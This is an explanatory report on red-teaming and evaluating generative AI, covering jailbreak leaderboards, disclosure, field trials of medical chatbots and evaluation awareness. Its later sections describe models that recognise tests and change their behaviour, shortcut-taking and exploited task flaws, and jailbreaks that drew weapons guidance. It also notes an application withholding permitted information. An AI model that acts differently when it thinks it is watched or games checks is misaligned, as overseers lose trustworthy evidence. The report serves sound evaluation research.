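Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Models made up 24% of these, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were apps, features, plugins and copilots (assistants built into other software). The difference matters because an attack that works on a model by itself may fail against a product with filters, and a product may have weaknesses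 that nobody can reach through the model alone.

Some of Microsoft's exercises had no attacker. In one, testers played people in distress, including someone grieving a loved one and someone who talked of self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when someone deliberately extracts it, yet most research assumes a hostile user.

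More recent reports also describe many problems outside the model. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that Google's security firm Mandiant tested before launch. The testers could make unauthorised changes to accounts, largely because of flaws in the software around the model. Mandiant sells this kind of testing and chose the case as an illustration, so the case does not show how common such flaws are.

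Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on a year of red-teaming agents already in use. Testers most consistently exploited the step at which a person is supposed to approve what an agent does. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this. If the health service relies on a receptionist to approve its booking agent's work, it should test whether the receptionist notices a bad booking.

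### An exercise on the patient chatbot

In the health service's safety case, testers had found slang for chest pain that got past the rule for forwarding such complaints to a nurse. The invented exercise below shows how they might have found this slang.

The service limits the red-teaming to two hazards from its log, patients staying at home in an emergency and dangerous advice about medicines. A separate security test covers the theft of patient records. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends that AI red teams copy the "rules of engagement" used in cybersecurity, in which the host and the testers agree on the scope, threat model and legal questions beforehand. The service's rules require testers to use a copy of the chatbot with invented patients, so that no test message reaches a nurse dealing with real ones. The service also promises not to take legal action against testers who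 follow the rules.

The testers use the same screen as patients, but they can also read the chatbot's instructions and the forwarding rule, which patients never see. Reading these saves time, since a tester can see at once that the rule depends on a list of words.

**Testers.** The team consists of an emergency doctor, two nurses, an interpreter, a former patient and someone experienced in testing language models. They have five days, or 30 person-days. The doctor knows which symptoms are easy to mistake for something harmless, and the interpreter knows what local people call them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech but less reliable in medicine, so the doctor and nurses assess the model's answers.

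**Severity.** The service defines its scale before the testing starts:

- 4: the advice could lead to death or lasting injury
- 3: it could delay necessary treatment
- 2: it could cause an unnecessary visit
- 1: it is confusing or rude

Two clinicians rate each finding independently. They separately record how likely a patient is to write such a message, because a dangerous answer to a message no patient would send is less urgent. On the second day, the interpreter types a local expression for chest pain, and the chatbot recommends rest. The team sends the message 20 times and gets the dangerous advice 14 times. Both clinicians rate the finding 4.

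**Repair.** Adding the expression to the list would fix only that expression. The underlying problem is that the rule responds only to particular words, so the service also adds a fixed question about chest pain at the start of every chat. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams repair them, so the people who find a flaw don't have to defend the repair.

For the retest, a new team writes fresh descriptions of emergencies, since the first team would tend to repeat its own ideas. The service also sends ordinary messages about colds to check whether the new question sends too many people to the nurse. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can create new risks and recommend several rounds of attack and repair.

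### What one success proves, and what none leaves open

The interpreter's message refutes any claim that the chatbot always recognises chest pain. It does not show how often patients will encounter this failure, because all 20 attempts, 14 of which failed, used the same message.

The team's overall results cannot supply the missing rate, because testers choose messages that they expect to cause trouble. Suppose the chatbot fails on 80% of messages with unlisted slang and 0.1% of all others, and that 0.5% of patients' messages contain such slang. The failure rate in use is

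0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.5%

A red team would see a failure rate of about 40% if it put slang in half of its messages, but 0.1% if it never thought of slang. Red-teaming can therefore make a product look much worse than it is in use, or better. For the same reason, the 3/n bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures does not apply to a red team's attempts.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how good the team is at finding flaws. If the service thinks that a serious flaw is as likely as not, and the team would find such a flaw with probability d, then the chance that one remains after a clean result is

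(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If a system has a 50% chance of containing a fault, and the red team has a 90% chance of finding the fault if it exists, a clean result cuts the chance of a fault to about 9%. If the team has only a 30% chance of finding it, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 41%. Usually nobody knows the team's detection rate. An organisation could estimate it by planting ten known faults in a test copy of the system and counting how many the team finds, though real faults may be harder to spot.

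### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful, and use it to rank models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings compare rates that don't measure the same thing. One study may use harsher requests, a more lenient judge or more attempts than another. For example, allowing ten independent tries instead of one would raise a 20% success rate to 89%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such rankings to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with one treatment to three-year survival with another.

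The wording of the testers' instructions affects the results of red-teaming. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the instructions from one line to several hundred words. They then had a language model attack five others 22,500 times, varying only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm. Naming a broad type of harm or one very specific harm worked better than naming a harm of intermediate specificity.

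The instructions came from real exercises with people, but the attacker was a program, so human testers might respond to them differently. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the instructions organisers write determine which risks an exercise can reveal, and that organisers should therefore publish those instructions.

### Effort and coverage

Testers can measure how much time, work or money they needed for the first success. In the chatbot exercise, the team took at most 12 person-days to find a failure of severity 4. If an equally skilled team then worked for all 30 person-days without finding one, this would be some evidence that such failures had become harder to find.

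The difficulty of finding a fault is a useful measure for deliberate attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the practical aim of cybersecurity as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. But this difficulty protects a model only until someone shares the method, after which others can use it with little effort. It is also a poor guide to accidental harm, because patients can trigger a fault without looking for one, by typing an everyday expression that a specialist might need a week to think of.

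For accidental harm, coverage is more useful. The service would list its hazards and record who looked for each one, for how long, in which languages and with what result. The record would show, for example, that nobody had tried messages from parents of small children. It can't reveal hazards missing from the list. Microsoft published its first list of the ways agents fail in April 2025 and added seven categories a year later, so a team that had covered the first list could still have missed all seven.

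### Four developers under the same attacks

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of leading models from four developers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested them with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

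| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs depend partly on how many attacks an attacker must try. If 63 in 1,000 work, the first success comes after about 16 tries on average, and if 18 work, it comes after about 56. If none of the 1,000 works, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, so Timm and colleagues can give only a lower limit on the cost. Because they drew the attacks at random from a defined pool, they can estimate a success rate for that pool, but not for real attackers. The rate depends heavily on how the attacks are chosen. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared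 with about 6% of the random ones.

The dollar figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. Other ways of estimating the cost changed the figures but not the ranking. The limits on answer length differed between models, but they rarely cut an answer short. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help anyone carry out an attack.

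*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every area. The full report requires success in only one area, and the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. But this is weak evidence of safety, because the automated grader missed 33% of the true successes in biology. If it missed the same share of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak.

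The two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks can still be jailbroken. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated FAR.AI talk, the speaker said that the group had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. Days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

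Biosecurity officials should look at the model with the weakest safeguards as well as the average, because an attacker can try another model if one refuses. Strong safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do little to stop someone who can get equally useful help from a competitor's model for less than $300 of effort.

### Whether red-teaming is for show

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve little. They accepted that companies might be using it effectively in private. A fair test of the charge is whether red-teaming findings lead to repairs or change decisions.

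Some red-team findings lead to fixes. When Microsoft's red team found that an outdated component made a video-processing product vulnerable, the product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. OpenAI's changes to the GPT-6.2 models' refusals, mentioned earlier, also followed jailbreak tests. FAR.AI writes in its newsletter that laboratories patch flaws before deployment, though only in general terms. Most of these accounts come from organisations that benefit from telling them.

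The most drastic change of decision came from outside the companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak in cybersecurity. Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone can report such jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement. If this account is right, a single finding was enough to interrupt a flagship product's release, but only with government pressure.

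Other findings seem to have had no effect. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the maker of Grok, with evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Grok 4.5 later resisted the expert's biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

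The charge is therefore true of only some exercises. A company that says only that its model "underwent red-teaming" has given no reason to believe that anything improved. It could instead publish how many serious problems the testers found, how many it fixed and the results of the retest, without revealing how the attacks worked.

### Who should lead

Developers can test a model long before release, know how it works and can fix it. But as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, developers also have an incentive not to learn how dangerous their models are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and benefit from rating them low.

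Outsiders have less reason to play down what they find, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, but bar participants from publishing their findings without consent. Other developers mostly exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected company and allow publication after a limited time. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has an interest in how this work is organised. The case for common grading is still strong, because a company cannot expect others to rely on its grading of its own failures.

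Developers can also use outside testers. Microsoft has formed an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, which could add languages and local knowledge that its own staff lack. Governments can contribute secret information about likely attackers, which is one reason the AI Security Institute gives for testing by governments.

Each of the three activities should have a different leader. Developers have to start the search for dangerous abilities, because only they have the model early enough, but government experts should be able to repeat it. Outsiders should lead the attacks on safeguards, because that is where the developer has most to gain from a clean result. The health service should lead the exercise on its own chatbot, because it knows the patients and has to answer for any harm. It would still need the model's provider to explain known weaknesses, and a team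 that took no part in the first exercise to do the retest.

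## What field testing shows about how people use AI

Unlike red-teaming, field testing can show how often problems arise in ordinary use and what people do about them. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI system's output as only the first step in a chain of events. A person must see the output, make sense of it and act on it before it can help or harm them. For example, a chatbot's warning about chest pain does not protect a patient who reads it but puts off seeking care.

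### From staged use to real use

Field testing takes three main forms. In simulated use, researchers recruit people and give them a situation to act out. In a controlled trial inside a working service, researchers randomly choose which staff or customers get the application, and the participants are dealing with real problems. In an analysis of usage records, researchers study what people did with an application after its release.

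| Form | Control | Privacy | Risk to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated use | High: researchers set the task and can assign people at random | Few problems, since the details can be invented | Low, but participants also have little at stake |
| Trial in a working service | Partial: assignment can be random, but cases vary and staff change their habits | Researchers need real records, with consent and without names | Real: bad advice can reach someone who is ill |
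| Usage records | Almost none over who uses the application or why | Hardest: people did not write their messages for researchers | The analysis adds little, but users have already faced any danger |

The closer a test is to real use, the harder it is to know the right answer. In a simulation, the researchers know what is wrong with the patient because they wrote the case. In a clinic, someone has to judge from the notes whether the diagnosis was right. Someone reading the records of a public chatbot often can't tell whether the user was ill.

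### NIST's ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications to NIST. Each of the pilot's three scenarios was a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk, as Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) explain in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*.

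| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous information, for example about biological materials |
| Meal Planner | Fit meals to a person's diet and allergies | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip with real places and workable times | False statements made with confidence |

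NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent the applications a short fixed script. The published meal-planning script (NIST, 2025) has eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy and a budget of $50. In red-teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, people asked about series they wanted to watch, meals that suited them and trips they might take, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed.

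Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. They judged, among other things, whether an application had broken its rules. Before a calibration step, the annotator could not decide in 111 of 741 judgements on that question. Field testers filled in questionnaires about how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

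Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how these answers become a score from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. They convert every label and questionnaire answer to that scale and average them in stages: over the answers to each question, over the questions, and over annotators and users. For field testers' answers they use the median instead of the mean. The overall score is the highest of the results from the three levels. For the meal planner, the last steps were

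Fixed prompts: (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 ≈ 6.30
Red-teaming: (3.74 + 3.05) / 2 ≈ 3.39
Field testing: (3.56 + 2.03) / 2 ≈ 2.80
Overall: max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30

The first line gives the average of the annotators' scores on five questions, such as whether the application did its basic job and whether it broke its rules. In the next two lines, the first number comes from the annotators and the second from the application's users.

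Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good result in one kind of test cannot cancel a bad result in another. But a very small test can then determine the outcome. The meal planner's 6.30, for example, comes from a short script, and averaging the three levels would have given 4.16.

### What the scores suggest

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
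| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: TV series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Application A did very well on fixed prompts and worse once people were involved, while Application C did the reverse. If these differences are real, no fixed correction can convert a scripted score into a field result, just as none could convert an API score into a website score.

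Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the gap in Application C's scores. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted messages badly, or the script may not resemble what people ask when they plan a meal. The first reason can explain only part of the gap, because annotators also read the field dialogues and gave them an average score of 2.84 on the same five questions, far below the 6.30 they gave for the script.

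Application B scored worst with field testers. They rated it 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, but 0.0 for spoilers, the best possible score. One explanation is that the application withheld information it was allowed to give, a problem that testing only for spoilers would not have revealed.

These readings are tentative. Each score comes from a different application doing a different task, so nobody can separate the effect of the application from the effect of the task. The scores also have no margins of error, and the published examples draw on questionnaires from only 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers. Greenberg and colleagues therefore do not rank the applications, and NIST barred participants from using the pilot to make claims about performance.

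More testers would make the scores more precise, but the tasks would still be stand-ins. NIST tries to keep the way people look for information while replacing the dangerous information with something harmless. This may work for studying how a filter responds to indirect questions, but it works less well for studying motives, since a person who wants to avoid spoilers has no reason to behave like one who wants to grow a pathogen. Field testers also lose nothing if a recipe is wrong, because they only have to say on a questionnaire whether they would cook it.

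### The public and medical chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford-led trial of 1,298 adults mentioned earlier, is also a simulation, but it has a control group and an agreed right answer for every case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered.

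The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

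| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about equally well on the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

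Choosing the right care matters more for safety than naming the illness, since a patient who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital. The models had no clear effect on that choice. Patients using a service's chatbot would still do much worse than the service might expect from the model's own score.

### Where the exchange broke down

The table shows that information was lost at two points. A relevant condition came up in about 95% of the models' answers to the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with people. It then appeared in roughly a third of people's final answers, so people left out about half of what the conversations had supplied.

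To explain the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, though all the participants lived in the United Kingdom.

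Two people given the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Their messages were very similar, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly. That detail may have changed the advice, though the researchers present the difference as inconsistency.

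The second loss came when people chose among the model's suggestions. A model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Having the chatbot end with a single clear instruction about what to do could reduce this loss.

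These results make the invented safety case for the patient chatbot look optimistic. In that case, only 4% of patients with an emergency left out the decisive symptom. In the Oxford sample, nine of 30 people gave an incomplete first message and never added to it. If 30% of patients left out the decisive symptom and the chatbot still missed half of those cases, the number of missed emergencies a month would be

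2,000 × (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.5) ≈ 314

The nurse's calls would reduce this to about 157, still far above the limit of 30. The 30% figure comes from very few conversations, and not every missing detail is decisive. Even so, a service whose own trial gave 4% should check whether its participants described their symptoms unusually well.

The researchers also tested two substitutes for human participants. The first was a set of 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. The second was language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real participants, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were either right in all ten trials or wrong in all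 ten. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 each. Real patients don't have to remember from a page whether their pain came on suddenly, but they may be too frightened to type clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The researchers are unsure whether higher scores on medical benchmarks would lead to better results with users.

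### AI in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool used there called AI Consult. It uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can overrule it.

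Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 20,589 visits to officers with the tool and 18,990 to officers without it. Without knowing which officers had the tool, 108 physicians checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. That works out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

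OpenAI made the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis, selected the physicians and employed several of the authors. The physicians did not know which group each visit belonged to, which reduces the room for bias. However, they saw only the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement could be in the record rather than the care. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

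Two OpenAI models also rated the same kind of notes, and their ratings showed larger benefits than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and by 19.1% in o3's. Since AI Consult also runs on an OpenAI model, these ratings may reflect the bias towards models of the same family that Carro and colleagues warn about, so the physicians' figure is safer to use.

The trial also showed how much the tool's effect depends on the clinic. The tool became slow when many officers used it at once, which staff discovered only after release, by watching officers at work. During the first month, officers with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the other group would have done. Penda then sped up the tool, coached officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in that month and 12.7% afterwards. The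 margins of error overlap, so part of the improvement may be chance, but the model was the same throughout.

### Fewer errors, but no clear gain for patients

Eight days after a visit, Penda called patients to ask how they were. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients had no recorded answer.

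A second trial measured patients' health more carefully. PATH (2025), a global health organisation, announced it in March 2025 as a test of whether the tool could reduce missed diagnoses and spare patients repeat visits. According to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

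Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to ReachMD. If each group had about half the patients, the difference of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of at least 0.6 points. The result is therefore compatible with the tool preventing a fifth of failures or causing 40% more. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports that it improved clinical decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

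A result like this can easily miss better decisions. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover within two weeks whatever the officer writes, and some mistakes take longer than that to cause harm. An officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's likely heart defect without AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed the defect. If she had sent the child home, the case might not have counted as a failure within 14 days. This case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it helps or misleads officers.

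The patient chatbot would be riskier to test in this way. In Kenya, a trained person who could recognise bad advice examined every patient and made the final decision. The health service could begin with what Penda calls shadow mode, in which the tool runs in the background and nobody sees its advice. The chatbot could read what callers tell the telephone nurses, and the service could compare its advice with the nurses' advice. This would expose no patient to the chatbot's mistakes, but it would not show how patients describe their symptoms to a machine or whether they follow its advice.

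### What usage records leave out

AI Consult logs more than 8,000 model calls a day. Penda's managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning still in place. After the coaching, this share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group, where warnings were logged but not shown to officers. The share of visits that began with a red warning also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to avoid mistakes.

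They could also have been learning what to write to avoid triggering the tool's alerts. The physicians' ratings help show how far the colours can be trusted.

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in the tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

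The signals contain useful information about diagnosis and treatment but almost none about the choice of tests. Even when the treatment signal was green, physicians found an error in a third of visits, so a manager who investigated only the red warnings would miss those errors.

Records of public chatbots leave out even more. The Oxford researchers knew which symptoms a participant had failed to mention because they had written the scenario, but a log shows only the symptoms the user typed. It also leaves out what the user concludes after the conversation ends. Someone reading only the Oxford transcripts would have found a relevant condition in about 69% of them, but would not have known that only about a third of people's final answers included one.

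Reports of harm can miss cases because somebody has to notice the harm and connect it with the visit. Penda lets any member of staff report a safety concern, and its reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Penda had earlier audited 100 random cases with a previous version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. By the 3/n rule, unsafe advice could still have occurred in up to 3% of cases, or 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year if officers had used the tool every time.

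Privacy limits what researchers can do with records. The first Penda study excluded 22% of otherwise eligible visits because the patient had not agreed to the clinic's general consent form. Staff also searched the notes for names and other identifying details and found them in about five per 10,000. Messages to a public chatbot probably contain many more such details, because patients are not trained to leave them out.

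After release, the health service should have clinicians read a random sample of conversations, including ones that triggered no alert. It should record which version of the model gave each answer and decide in advance which findings would make it suspend the chatbot. It should also phone patients to ask what they did next. Patients who stayed at home with a heart attack are among the least likely to answer, so the service should also check hospital admissions and deaths.

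## Whether behaviour in tests carries over to deployment

Monitoring can show how a product behaves only once people are using it. Before release, the health service and the developer of its model have to rely on tests, so they need external validity, meaning that their test results also hold outside the test. An inability argument works only if a model that failed for the testers would also fail for an attacker, and a hazard analysis works only if later patients resemble those in the trial.

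Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a model's performance in tests before release and in the real world. They name three limits of current testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. High benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and one study they cite found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from high-scoring models in more than 300,000 real interactions. Testers also cannot foresee every way a model might fail, because people will use it for so many things.

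Better benchmarks would narrow this gap, but even a well-made test can mislead for four separate reasons.

| Why a result may not carry over | Claim it weakens most | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test and behaves differently | What the model tends to do, such as "this agent rarely breaks rules" | Compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in similar real use |
| The model performs below its ability | What the model cannot do | Train the model further and compare the score with other evidence of ability |
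| The product changes after the test | How safe a particular application is | Retest after changes named in advance |
| Users or surroundings differ or change | What happens to the people affected | Field trials and monitoring |

### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. OpenAI says that the ability grows with each generation of models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Newer models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones, for instance because the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

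The effect on a measured rate depends on two things, how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour then changes:

B = r × t + (1 − r) × u

Here B is the rate of rule-breaking that testers observe, and r is the share of test runs in which the agent recognises the test. The agent breaks rules at rate t when it thinks it is being tested and at rate u otherwise. As an invented example, suppose r is 60%, t is 2% and u is 10%. Testers would observe a rate of 5.2%. If the agent mistook only 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate in use would be 9.6%, nearly twice as high. If t and u were equal, the observed rate would match the rate in use however often the agent recognised the test.

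Published figures for r vary widely, partly because testers count different things. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for written signs that six models with published weights recognised the test, and found none in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness of the test in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

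According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's latest figure for evaluation awareness is 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audits, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic counts a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state connect its recognition that it is being tested to a concrete choice.

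Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Somebody who counted only these mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

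Readings of a model's internal state might reveal what its written reasoning omits, but researchers first need to check that such readings are accurate. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. The model added the symbol to 90.8% of its answers on a multiple-choice exam and to 7.7% of its answers in real conversations, so a model can also misidentify ordinary use as a test. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal state, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues. Anthropic's tools may work better on its own models, but this result is a reason to treat the 43% with caution.

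### Safer in the test, or less safe

In one kind of test, OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they knew somebody was watching, contrary to what one might expect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings during long tasks with how they behaved in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

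All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. They wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their guess about what the test was measuring seems to have mattered more than whether they recognised that it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This makes sense, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick will think it should ignore it.

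An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the right purpose and fell substantially when it was told the wrong one. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, done in a couple of days, in which behaviour changed in the more worrying direction. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's deliberate traps, yet it exploited the flaws in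 an ordinary programming task. The large drop comes from a single task, so evaluators cannot use it to correct Fable 5.2's test results in general.

Testers therefore have to measure the direction and size of the effect for each new model. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but says little or nothing about how its behaviour then changes. In terms of the formula above, Anthropic has estimated something close to r but has not given t or u. Anthropic described the effects on Opus 4.8, an earlier model, as apparently modest, but that is a poor guide to how Mythos 5.2 responds.

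Developers can also make the test more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a simulation in which models suspect they are being tested about as often as they do in production. The simulation was also meant to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would be closer in at least 8 of 11 categories about one time in nine, so the evidence for its accuracy is encouraging but weak.

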